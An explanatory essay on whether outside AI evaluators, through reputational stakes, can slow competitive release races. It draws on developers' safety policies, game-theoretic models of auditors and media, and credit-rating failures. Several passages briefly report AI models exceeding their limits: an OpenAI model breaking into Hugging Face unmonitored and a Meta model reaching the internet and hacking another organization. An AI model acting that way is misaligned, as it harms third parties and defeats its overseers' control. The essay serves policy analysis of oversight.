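# Can independent evaluators with reputations at stake slow the race to deploy AI?

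## How an outside verdict could slow a release

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or computer code on request. Developers, the companies that build generative AI models or sell products based on them, compete to get their models into offices, schools, hospitals and homes. They often release them before anyone understands well what can go wrong. Governments can restrain developers by law, and developers can restrain themselves. Another possible restraint is the public verdict of an evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's systems or examines its practices. A bad verdict can damage the developer's reputation. The evaluator also has a reputation to lose, which gives it a reason to get the verdict right.

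### Why developers release early

Suppose two developers have new models of about equal strength, and each model needs three more months of safety testing. If both wait, neither falls behind. But each can see that if it waits alone, its rival will sign up the customers, and that if its rival waits, it will do better by releasing first than by waiting too. So both release now, although each would have preferred that both wait. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Race pressure is the gain from releasing before rivals, which a developer gives up if it waits to finish safety work.

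In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

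Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has changed its safety rules for this reason. It originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI identifies the company's main justification as a collective action problem: the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and one that slowed alone would fall behind. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have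 such a model. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a written rule about what it may do when a rival is less careful. The rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Section 4.3, "Marginal risk", covers the case where another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI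 can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, but only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

One argument for such a clause is that strict guards on one product protect fewer people if anyone can already get the same dangerous capability from an unguarded product. The conditions also rule out cutting safeguards secretly or all the way down to the rival's level. But they tie OpenAI's minimum to the conduct of a less careful company, and OpenAI itself decides whether the facts that trigger the clause are true. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Under the clause, a credible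 public report that another developer's safeguards are weak could also have the side effect of giving OpenAI the confirmation it needs to relax its own.

The April 2025 text still appears to be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework. By then, one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. But when OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, it applied the existing thresholds and linked to its April 2025 announcement. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement framework by early December.

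Developers could in principle escape the race by agreeing to wait, but Felstead (2026) warns in Lawfare that US antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. An outside verdict requires no agreement between rivals because it makes an early release less profitable for each developer separately.

### Five links from a finding to a delay

For a verdict to delay a release, five things have to go right.

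1. The evaluator finds the problem. Developers can miss things by not looking: OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. An outsider may look where the developer did not, but often needs the developer's permission. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants testing by third parties.

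2. The evaluator can publish. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, told a 2024 workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend "safe harbors", meaning legal protection for outside evaluators. Contracts matter as well. Anthropic's policy is that outside reviewers of its risk reports must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

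3. People believe the verdict. Lama Ahmad, who managed outside testing at OpenAI, told the same workshop that no clear framework existed to show which evaluators were trustworthy, and on which subjects. Secrecy makes belief harder to earn. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, some of its conclusions rested on company information that readers could not see. They had to take METR's word.

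4. The verdict costs the developer something. In August 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed security incidents involving their models, US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of a member of Congress, Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The developers had made those disclosures themselves, so the episode is evidence that officials react to bad news about AI. It is weaker evidence that an evaluator could set off the same reaction.

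5. The cost exceeds the gain from going early, a condition that models of technology races state in numbers. Waiting can be expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and put the cost of its new monitoring at roughly a fifth of the computing power used by the activity it watches. A verdict that loses a developer one customer will not outweigh sums like these. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even though going back on a public safety promise invites criticism. It judged falling behind to be worse.

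The chain can easily fail even when each link is fairly strong. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. That figure is only an illustration, and the links are surely not independent in practice. An evaluator that people already believe will find it easier to get access, and an unfavorable verdict from it will hurt the developer more.

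A verdict that comes after the release can also do some good, provided the developer expected it. If a company knows that an evaluator will test its product in the first week and that customers will read the result, it has a reason to fix faults before the release.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and journalism

People often use "audit" for any outside check on an AI company, which hides large differences in what the checker is able to find.

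In an evaluation, an outsider tries to learn what a system does or how dangerous it is. An evaluator might spend weeks trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and then report how often it succeeded. An audit compares a developer's claims or conduct with a stated standard. Anthropic's policy provides for both kinds of check. Outside reviewers of its risk reports should comment on the quality of the reasoning and the overall level of risk. About once a year, a third party should also check whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass such an audit with a dangerous model if it had followed its own procedures.

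Certification ends in a mark or a license. The certifier checks a product against set criteria, and buyers rely on the mark without reading any report, as they do with the safety mark on an electric kettle. If the law or a large customer requires the mark, the certifier can stop a sale by refusing it. Journalists have no right of access and no fixed standard, but they can publish quickly and they hear from insiders. According to The Decoder, reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews appeared before the company revised its framework in April 2025. Journalists also report evaluators' findings to people who don't read technical papers.

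Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research makes another distinction, between producing facts and analyzing evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute produces facts when it tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities. METR analyzed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. Shlegeris suspects that when the risks become serious, outsiders should produce only a small share of the relevant facts and the companies will report the rest. Evaluators would then need to be able to tell when a company's account is incomplete.

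### Two reputations at stake

A developer's reputational stake is the trust, business or funding it would lose if someone showed that its product was unsafe or its claims were untrue. Evaluators use this stake to put pressure on developers. The stake is largest for a company that markets itself as careful, and small for one whose customers don't care about safety.

An evaluator's reputational stake is what it would lose if someone showed that it was wrong, dishonest or careless. It can damage its reputation by passing a dangerous system, condemning a sound one, or causing harm itself. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked another organization's system. Meta traced the access to a setup mistake by an independent testing company.

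An evaluator's concern for its reputation can also make it less candid. An evaluator that depends on access to developers needs them to see it as easy to work with, and it may protect that reputation first. Being paid by the firm it evaluates adds to the temptation, as it did for credit rating agencies before 2008 and pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Shlegeris says Redwood mostly avoids this problem because it depends little on official ties with developers, and losing them would be a nuisance rather than a threat to its existence. Anthropic requires similar independence of its outside reviewers, ruling out any team whose finances or standing could not survive without continued work from Anthropic and similar companies. This is a good condition, but Anthropic still picks the reviewers, subject to approval by a separate body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's policy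 requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

### Independent, believed, or both

An evaluator is independent if no payment from the developer it evaluates, tie to that developer or control by it could change the findings. An evaluator is credible to the degree that customers, officials and the public believe it and act on what it reports. It can have either quality without the other.

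AI Lab Watch, a website that graded AI companies on safety, used public information, so it did not need the companies' cooperation. It at first gave Google a poor grade for security because Google had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then said they found the site less credible. He says that marking companies down for silence gives them a reason to disclose, but insiders who know more can dismiss the grade as uninformed. If the grader makes its best guess instead, a company with something to hide benefits from keeping quiet.

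Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms, and investors relied on its approval of the energy company Enron's accounts. But Enron was also a client that Andersen could hardly afford to lose. After the fraud in those accounts came out in 2001, both firms collapsed. Andersen lost its reputation almost completely, but too late to protect anyone who had trusted the accounts.

### Who can make a verdict costly

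An evaluator can delay a release only if other people read its verdict and respond by withholding something the developer wants.

Business customers can withhold orders or require a satisfactory outside test before buying. Insurers can refuse to cover harm caused by a product or charge more to cover it, which matters most when a customer will not use the product uninsured. The public can stop using a product, and voters can support stricter laws. One person closing an account costs a developer almost nothing, so public anger usually slows a release only if it prompts larger customers or officials to act.

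Officials can withhold government contracts, permission where the law requires it, and their goodwill when they write new rules. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also faced a voluntary federal review process, whose details the government had not published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Staff can withhold their work, and a developer cannot quickly replace experienced researchers. OpenAI had by then lost several senior people, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work. That is one observer's opinion, and the Axios report gives no reasons for the departures. Still, staff are well placed to act on a verdict because they can often check it against what they see at work.

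Investors can withhold money, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But investors also want growth. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, while another called the company's warnings credible. An investor who reads a damaging verdict may press for a safer product, or for better publicity and an earlier release.

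## Models of reviewers in a technology race

A developer waits if

chance of a published bad verdict × share of the audience that believes it × loss if everyone believed it > gain from going early.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer needs three more months to fix a fault in a new AI model. If it releases the model now, there is a 50% chance that an evaluator will find the fault and publish a report. About 40% of customers would believe the report. If all customers believed it, the developer would lose $500 million. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × $500 million, or $100 million. Releasing three months early would earn an extra $60 million, so the developer waits.

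Then a rival releases a similar product, and the developer now loses customers to the rival with each month of delay. The gain from releasing early rises to $120 million, so the developer releases early, although the fault and the evaluator are unchanged. The developer would wait again only if the evaluator could convince more than 48% of customers or the chance of publication rose above 60%.

This calculation slightly overstates evaluators' influence, because three months of work may not remove the risk of a bad verdict. If a 10% risk remained, waiting would save the developer $80 million rather than $100 million. But a rival's release can reduce the gain from hurrying if the rival has already captured the market.

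Much of the theory of AI races concerns developers' incentives to favor speed over safety. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how a valuable first place weakens the incentive to be safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that splitting the industry among more developers shifts its resources toward speed.

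The left-hand side depends on how hard evaluators decide to look. Evaluators and developers each base their decisions partly on what the other does, and most models of this interplay use evolutionary game theory. The modeler starts with groups whose members each follow a simple rule, such as "never spend money on safety". Members meet, collect payoffs and sometimes compare themselves with a peer. The better the peer has done, the more likely they are to copy the peer's rule. Occasionally, a member tries a different rule at random. The modeler then works out which rules spread. An outcome is stable if the few who try something else do worse and switch back. These models suit a young industry, where people are still learning what works, because they don't assume that anyone calculates perfectly.

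### How to pay an auditor

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines how a government should pay auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad ones. The model has 50 developers and 50 auditors, and every developer must have an auditor.

Auditors first choose whether to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality auditor invests in tools and skilled staff, which leaves it with a loss of 1, and in the main runs it catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time. A low-quality auditor breaks even and catches nobody. Developers see which kind of auditor they face and then follow one of three rules: always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only under a high-quality auditor.

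In the paper's model, developers race in pairs for a prize. Skipping safety work makes a developer faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. In one setting, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time, safety costs 1, an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, and its risk of disaster is 60%. Two safe developers expect to earn 49 each, and two unsafe ones 30 each. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one expects 60, because it collects the prize 1.5 times as fast and escapes disaster 40% of the time. Without auditors, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers skip safety work.

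A high-quality auditor removes the temptation to cut corners, because a developer it catches must slow to half the safe speed and will probably lose the race. The expected payoff from cutting corners against a safe rival therefore falls below 49. Bova uses the term "dilemma zone" for the range of risks in which developers cut corners but society would prefer that they didn't. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to about 78%. At lower risks society gains more from speed, and at higher risks developers are careful even without an auditor.

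The outcome now depends on whether auditors benefit from doing high-quality work. The table shows an auditor's profit under three ways of paying 1.2 per developer, assuming developers act safely only when their auditor is high-quality. The figures follow from Bova's payoffs.

| How the government pays | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
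| Bounty for each unsafe developer caught | −1 | 0 |
| Fee that the auditor must return if it missed an unsafe developer | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the flat fee, auditors do better by putting in less effort. The bounty also fails, though it looks more efficient because the government pays only for results. Developers facing a high-quality auditor behave well, so the auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then stops investing in quality, and the developers go back to cutting corners. In the long run, no auditor in the dilemma zone invests. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a high-quality auditor still has nobody to catch.

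In the third scheme, which Bova calls "vigilant incentives", the government pays every auditor and takes the money back from any that let an unsafe developer through. A high-quality auditor can therefore earn its fee by deterring unsafe development, even if it never finds any. The fee only has to exceed the profit gap between low-quality and high-quality auditors, which is 1 in this model. High-quality auditing then becomes common in the dilemma zone, though not universal. Once developers act safely regardless of the auditor, low-quality auditors keep their fees too, and some auditors return to low-quality work until unsafe development comes back.

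Bova points out that a rating system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives the most trust to auditors who catch developers, and if auditors need that trust to win work. Such a system could also tempt auditors to exaggerate. In the model, the market for good auditing survived when the bounty made up 10% of the reward but collapsed at 20%. An evaluator known only for exposing scandals would thus have little reason to keep looking once developers improved. Bova advises rewarding truthfulness instead, including well-founded reports that a product is safe.

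Cutting the number of developers from 50 to 10 weakened the benefit of vigilant incentives. This makes the result less comforting for the real industry, where only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Bova concedes that such companies may plan ahead rather than copy their peers. The scheme also needs a government that can discover what auditors missed. Bova expects developers to pay more to auditors they think will be lenient, but the model doesn't include this effect, which has been studied in research on credit rating agencies.

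### Commentators who may not investigate

In Bova's model the government disciplines auditors. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, look at evaluators whom only their reputation disciplines. They call them commentators and have journalists and other opinion leaders in mind. The model has four groups:

- Commentators either pay to investigate a developer, and are then always right, or guess.
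- Users either follow the commentator's advice or never adopt AI.
- Developers build safe products at an extra cost, or unsafe ones.
- Regulators either pay to enforce the rules or do nothing.

A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses some from a wrong one. A developer earns money only if the user adopts its product, so an investigation that exposes an unsafe product costs the developer the whole sale. Safe development is stable, with commentators investigating, users following them and regulators doing nothing, when two conditions hold:

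- the cost of investigating is less than the chance that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained by being right + reputation lost by being wrong);
- the extra cost of a safe product is less than the income from a sale.

For the first condition, Balabanova and colleagues mostly set the chance of a wrong guess at 50% and the reputation lost by an error at 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, any positive reward for being right meets the condition. If it costs 5, the reward must exceed 9, more than twice the 4 that a developer earns from a sale. Thorough tests of a leading AI model are expensive, so the second case may describe them better. The condition is also harder to meet when guesses are usually right. If nine products in ten were safe, a commentator who approved everything without investigating would rarely be wrong.

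The team also studied commentators who investigate regulators instead. Safe development can be stable in this case too, but only if the fine for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety and regulators gain more from users' adoption than they spend on enforcement.

If an unsafe product leaves users worse off than no product, the model also has a bad stable outcome in which nobody investigates, nobody adopts AI and developers neglect safety. A lone commentator who starts investigating spends resources but has no readers, so reputation can't easily create an audience in this model, though it can sustain one.

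The follow-up *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removed the regulator and made the investigators fallible. Users can pay for a good media outlet that is right 90% of the time, follow a free one that is right half the time, always adopt the AI, or never adopt it. With a sale worth 0.4 to the developer, safe development could spread as long as the good outlet cost users less than about 0.35 and safety cost developers less than about 0.25.

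Even within those limits, safety rose and fell in cycles. When most products were safe, users stopped paying for the good outlet and adopted everything. Developers then released unsafe products, and users went back to the good outlet. The outcome also depended on the starting mix of behavior, and 38.6% of the almost 1.2 million mixes tested ended with unsafe products that nobody used. That state need not be permanent, because users and developers left it in simulations where they occasionally tried something new at random.

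### Small harms, late harms and disasters

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) cautions against taking models of this kind at face value. These models share the optimistic assumption that when a customer uses an unsafe product, something goes wrong, people notice, and the customer leaves.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this process over ten rounds between a user and a developer. A sale earns the developer 4, and safety costs it 0.5. The user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Users can pay to check the product, which may only mean looking up its audit results. They can also leave after a bad round, or check less often once the developer has earned their trust.

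The outcome depended on the cost of checking. In runs where the penalty for unsafe development was only 0.1, developers still became safe when a check cost 0.1. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users then abandoned the product. Bashir and colleagues also found that a situation where developers are safe and everyone adopts their products without checking is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. An evaluator that publishes clear results for free can therefore do some good just by lowering the cost of checking, but users still have to read the results.

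The threat of losing repeat business is the main incentive for safety in this model. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round, or 35 over ten rounds. An unsafe one earns 3.9 once, and then the user leaves. But if the harm took years to appear, an unsafe developer could keep earning 3.9 a round and would have 35.1 after nine rounds, more than the safe developer earns in all ten.

The condition for waiting is also harder to meet when the loss comes later. In the invented example at the start, the developer faced an expected loss of $100 million. If that loss came three years after release, and the developer valued money a year away at a sixth less than money today, it would count as about $58 million. That is below the original $60 million gain, so the developer would release even without a rival.

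Very large harms cause a different problem. A user who loses 0.8 to an unsafe product can learn from it and soon recover the loss, because a safe product yields an expected 3.9 a round after the cost of checking. If the first failure instead lost the user 400, ten good rounds would recover less than a tenth of it. The developer can't lose more than it has, however much damage it does to others. Many of those others, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model, were never its customers, so they can't respond by switching to another developer. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers harm to the immediate user but not to society.

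When disasters are rare, it is also hard to tell good evaluators from bad ones. In Bova's model, the government always learns when a lazy auditor has let an unsafe developer through. If it learned only through disasters, and they exposed one such failure in a hundred, a lazy auditor would nearly always keep its fee. The fee would then have to exceed 100 rather than 1 to make good auditing worthwhile. Commentators likewise have no reputational reason to investigate if nobody can tell a correct recommendation from a wrong one.

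Evaluators of rare dangers therefore need another way to show that they are right. Bova suggests judging auditors by how well they spot small departures from safety rules, which happen more often than disasters. This works only if the methods that catch small faults also catch dangerous ones. A team that excels at finding a chatbot's rude answers may be poor at judging whether the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon.

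Developers have a reason to slow down if a disaster would ruin them too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking developers that can each race, pause or go at any speed in between. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading developer is ahead of that research, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

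The outcome depends on how likely the disaster is. In one example, safety research moves at half the top speed of development, a developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. If the danger, measured as a rate of disaster, is below 0.5, keeping pace with safety research is not stable, because either developer gains by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace are stable. Above 1, a developer gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. So even a catastrophe that is as bad as possible for both developers can fail to stop the race if they think it unlikely enough. The developers in this model count only their own lost profits, so they accept more risk than the public would.

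Restraint is harder when developers keep new AI models to themselves for a time before releasing them, because one developer can build a lead before the other notices. When the danger is moderate, restraint survives only if the other notices quickly. An outside evaluator who could report promptly on unreleased AI models would shorten the delay, though the paper doesn't include one.

Distrust can be even more harmful in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which assumes that a developer that stops cannot restart. If each developer learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. They also race forever whenever each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. Learning sooner usually helps, but when trust is moderate, it can tempt each developer to wait for the other to stop first.

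### When a warning speeds up a rival

A bad verdict hurts the developer it concerns, but competitors can also learn from it, an effect this section has not yet considered. If an evaluator reports that an AI model can break into well-defended computers, rivals learn that its developer knows how to build one.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has proof of a danger in its own system. A public warning lets others protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. A rival then decides whether to speed up. In Ding's illustration, 70% of developers with such proof have made a technical advance, and the rival benefits from speeding up if it is at least 60% sure that the other developer has made one.

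Advanced developers have more to lose if a rival chases them, so they withhold warnings more often. This makes a voluntary warning weaker evidence of progress, and the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If developers had to publish every finding that could prompt a warning, the evidence would not be weakened in this way, and the rival would put the chance of an advance at 70% and speed up after every warning. Evaluators who publish everything they find could have the same effect.

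When developers could also report privately to the people who would repair the software, the rival sped up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grew more than sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.16 percentage points. But when the reward for warnings was high enough and there was no private channel, the rival always sped up, and warnings raised the risk of an accident.

These results come from chosen parameter values. Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, but we can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The effect also requires that more dangerous models be more technically advanced. Rivals learn little about a developer's technical lead from a report that its safeguards are careless, so such a report should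 give them less reason to hurry than a report that its AI model is dangerously capable.

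## Credit ratings before 2008 and pollution audits in Gujarat

In most models of reviewers, the fear of losing a good reputation helps keep an evaluator honest. Credit rating agencies had strong reputations to protect before the 2008 financial crisis, yet they gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that soon lost much of their value. The firms selling those securities chose and paid the agencies. In 2009, researchers and the state regulator in Gujarat, India, began an experiment that stopped polluting factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and the auditors' reports became much more accurate.

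### Issuers paid for their own grades

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower, or issuer, may be a company selling bonds or a bank selling securities built from other people's loans. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch are the dominant rating agencies. According to Becker and Milbourn's *Reputation and competition* (2009), the agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers in the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings. By 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the sum borrowed for most deals, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond issue.

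This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. Investors want accurate ratings, but issuers want high ones, which let them borrow more cheaply. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only "investment grade" securities, those rated BBB or better, so a high rating brings in buyers even if some of them doubt it. Investors who already own a security also don't want it downgraded. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* includes the observation that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends".

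The conflict mattered most for mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold the right to the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. The senior tranche received payments first and the junior tranches absorbed losses first, so the senior tranche could look safe even when the loans were risky. But it would lose money if too many borrowers stopped paying at once. Banks also pooled tranches from many such deals and divided the new pool into tranches.

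Most securities built from the riskier kinds of home loan had an investment-grade rating from at least one agency, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress. In its final report, the commission counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's rated AAA from 2000 to 2007. In 2006, Moody's gave that rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day, and 83% of those it rated AAA that year were later downgraded. Across all securities divided into slices, or tranches, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of those had been rated AAA, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz's *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009).

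Some of this was honest error. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the agency's data and assumptions had significantly underestimated how bad things could get. But there is also evidence of leniency. An analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in April 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes that message and describes research by Griffin and Tang, who found that agencies often adjusted the output of their risk models before settling on a rating, and that the adjustments tended to raise the rating. In 2011, Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, so the agency had better judgments available than the ratings it sold. The gap between the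 two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

### When reputation is enough

The agencies argued in their defense that concern for their reputations kept them from being lax. In June 2007 a stock analyst reported S&P's position as "reputation is more important than revenues." Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) examined this defense with a mathematical model in *Rating the raters* and found that it holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

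A simplified version shows why. Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year from ordinary bonds and $10 million from complex securities, and would lose the $10 million if it refused to inflate those ratings. Inflating them carries a 10% risk of exposure, which would cost the agency five years of income from both businesses. The expected loss is 0.1 × 5 × $110 million, or $55 million, so the agency stays honest. If income from complex securities grows to $200 million, the expected loss rises to 0.1 × 5 × $300 million, or $150 million, but the agency would lose $200 million by staying honest, so it inflates the ratings.

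In the model of Mathis and colleagues, a rating agency that depends on complex products for its income is lax at least some of the time. It can build its reputation with accurate ratings, and once that reputation is good enough, it inflates every rating. As evidence, they show that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years. That fits their model, but risk models that underestimated risk could have produced a similar trend.

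Bolton and colleagues give an exact condition for honesty. In their model, an agency privately concludes that a product is either good or bad, and the issuer pays only for a good rating. If the agency calls a bad product good and the product defaults, investors ignore the agency from then on. An agency that has found a product bad will say so if

fee for a good rating < chance that its finding is correct × chance that a bad product defaults × value of its future business.

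If the finding is 80% reliable, bad products default 25% of the time and future business is worth $10 million, the right-hand side is $2 million. The agency would turn down $1 million to inflate the rating but would accept $3 million. If the chance of default falls to 10%, as it might while house prices are rising, the right-hand side drops to $800,000, and the agency would accept the $1 million.

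Ratings may therefore be least accurate when markets look healthiest. In a boom, there are fewer defaults to expose bad ratings, and more investors take ratings on trust, so issuers will pay more for a favorable one. Using a model in which the value of a reputation changes over time, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010) also find in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in booms.

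The condition probably makes reputation look stronger than it is, because Bolton and colleagues assume that a default reveals whether the agency lied. In practice, an agency can claim it made an honest mistake, and many bonds take ten or twenty years to mature. *Believe Only What You See*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses this problem to explain why agencies did a decent job on bonds but failed on mortgage securities. It argues that investors could verify bond ratings but effectively could not verify ratings of the newer, more complex products.

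### Evaluator shopping

Evaluator shopping is choosing the evaluator that seems likely to be most lenient. Rating agencies made this easy by telling an issuer what rating they proposed and usually charging only if the issuer decided to publish it. An issuer that disliked the proposed rating could try another agency. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitted that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." Investors could not tell which agencies had looked at a product but not been hired to rate it.

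Ratings shopping misleads investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives a bad product a good rating 20% of the time. If the issuer can approach two agencies whose mistakes are unrelated, its chance of getting at least one good rating rises to 36%, and with three agencies it rises to 49%. The issuer then publishes only the good ratings. Real agencies use similar data and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true increase would be smaller.

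For this reason, Bolton and colleagues find that one honest agency can serve the market better than two. Sophisticated investors treat a missing rating as a bad sign, but trusting investors do not, so issuers can raise their prices and sell only to the trusting ones. The harm comes from hiding ratings. If issuers had to buy and publish both ratings, two agencies would give investors more information than one. The agencies would also have no reason to lie, because they would earn the same fee whatever they reported.

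In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three big agencies to agree that issuers would pay for the initial analysis in advance. This weakened the incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers could still suppress one they disliked. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend requiring agencies to publish every rating an issuer asks for. They also want a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful work.

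A bank that received a poor rating could also rearrange the security's tranches so that the top one just qualified for a good rating. In Bolton's model, this benefits only those selling the security or its rating, and trusting investors overpay.

Big clients had the most power over the rating agencies. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals examined by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. An agency that offended one of them risked losing many deals.

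### More agencies and worse ratings

Many officials and investors hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of Fitch, long a distant third behind Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare ratings where competition had increased a lot with those where it had increased less.

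Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched the market's pricing of bonds less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Company accounts predicted default as well as before, so default had not become harder to predict.

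Ratings shopping probably doesn't explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. A more likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits the two older agencies could expect, so they had less to lose by being lax.

Economists still disagree about the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, added controls for differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Evidence on governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016 is mixed too. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

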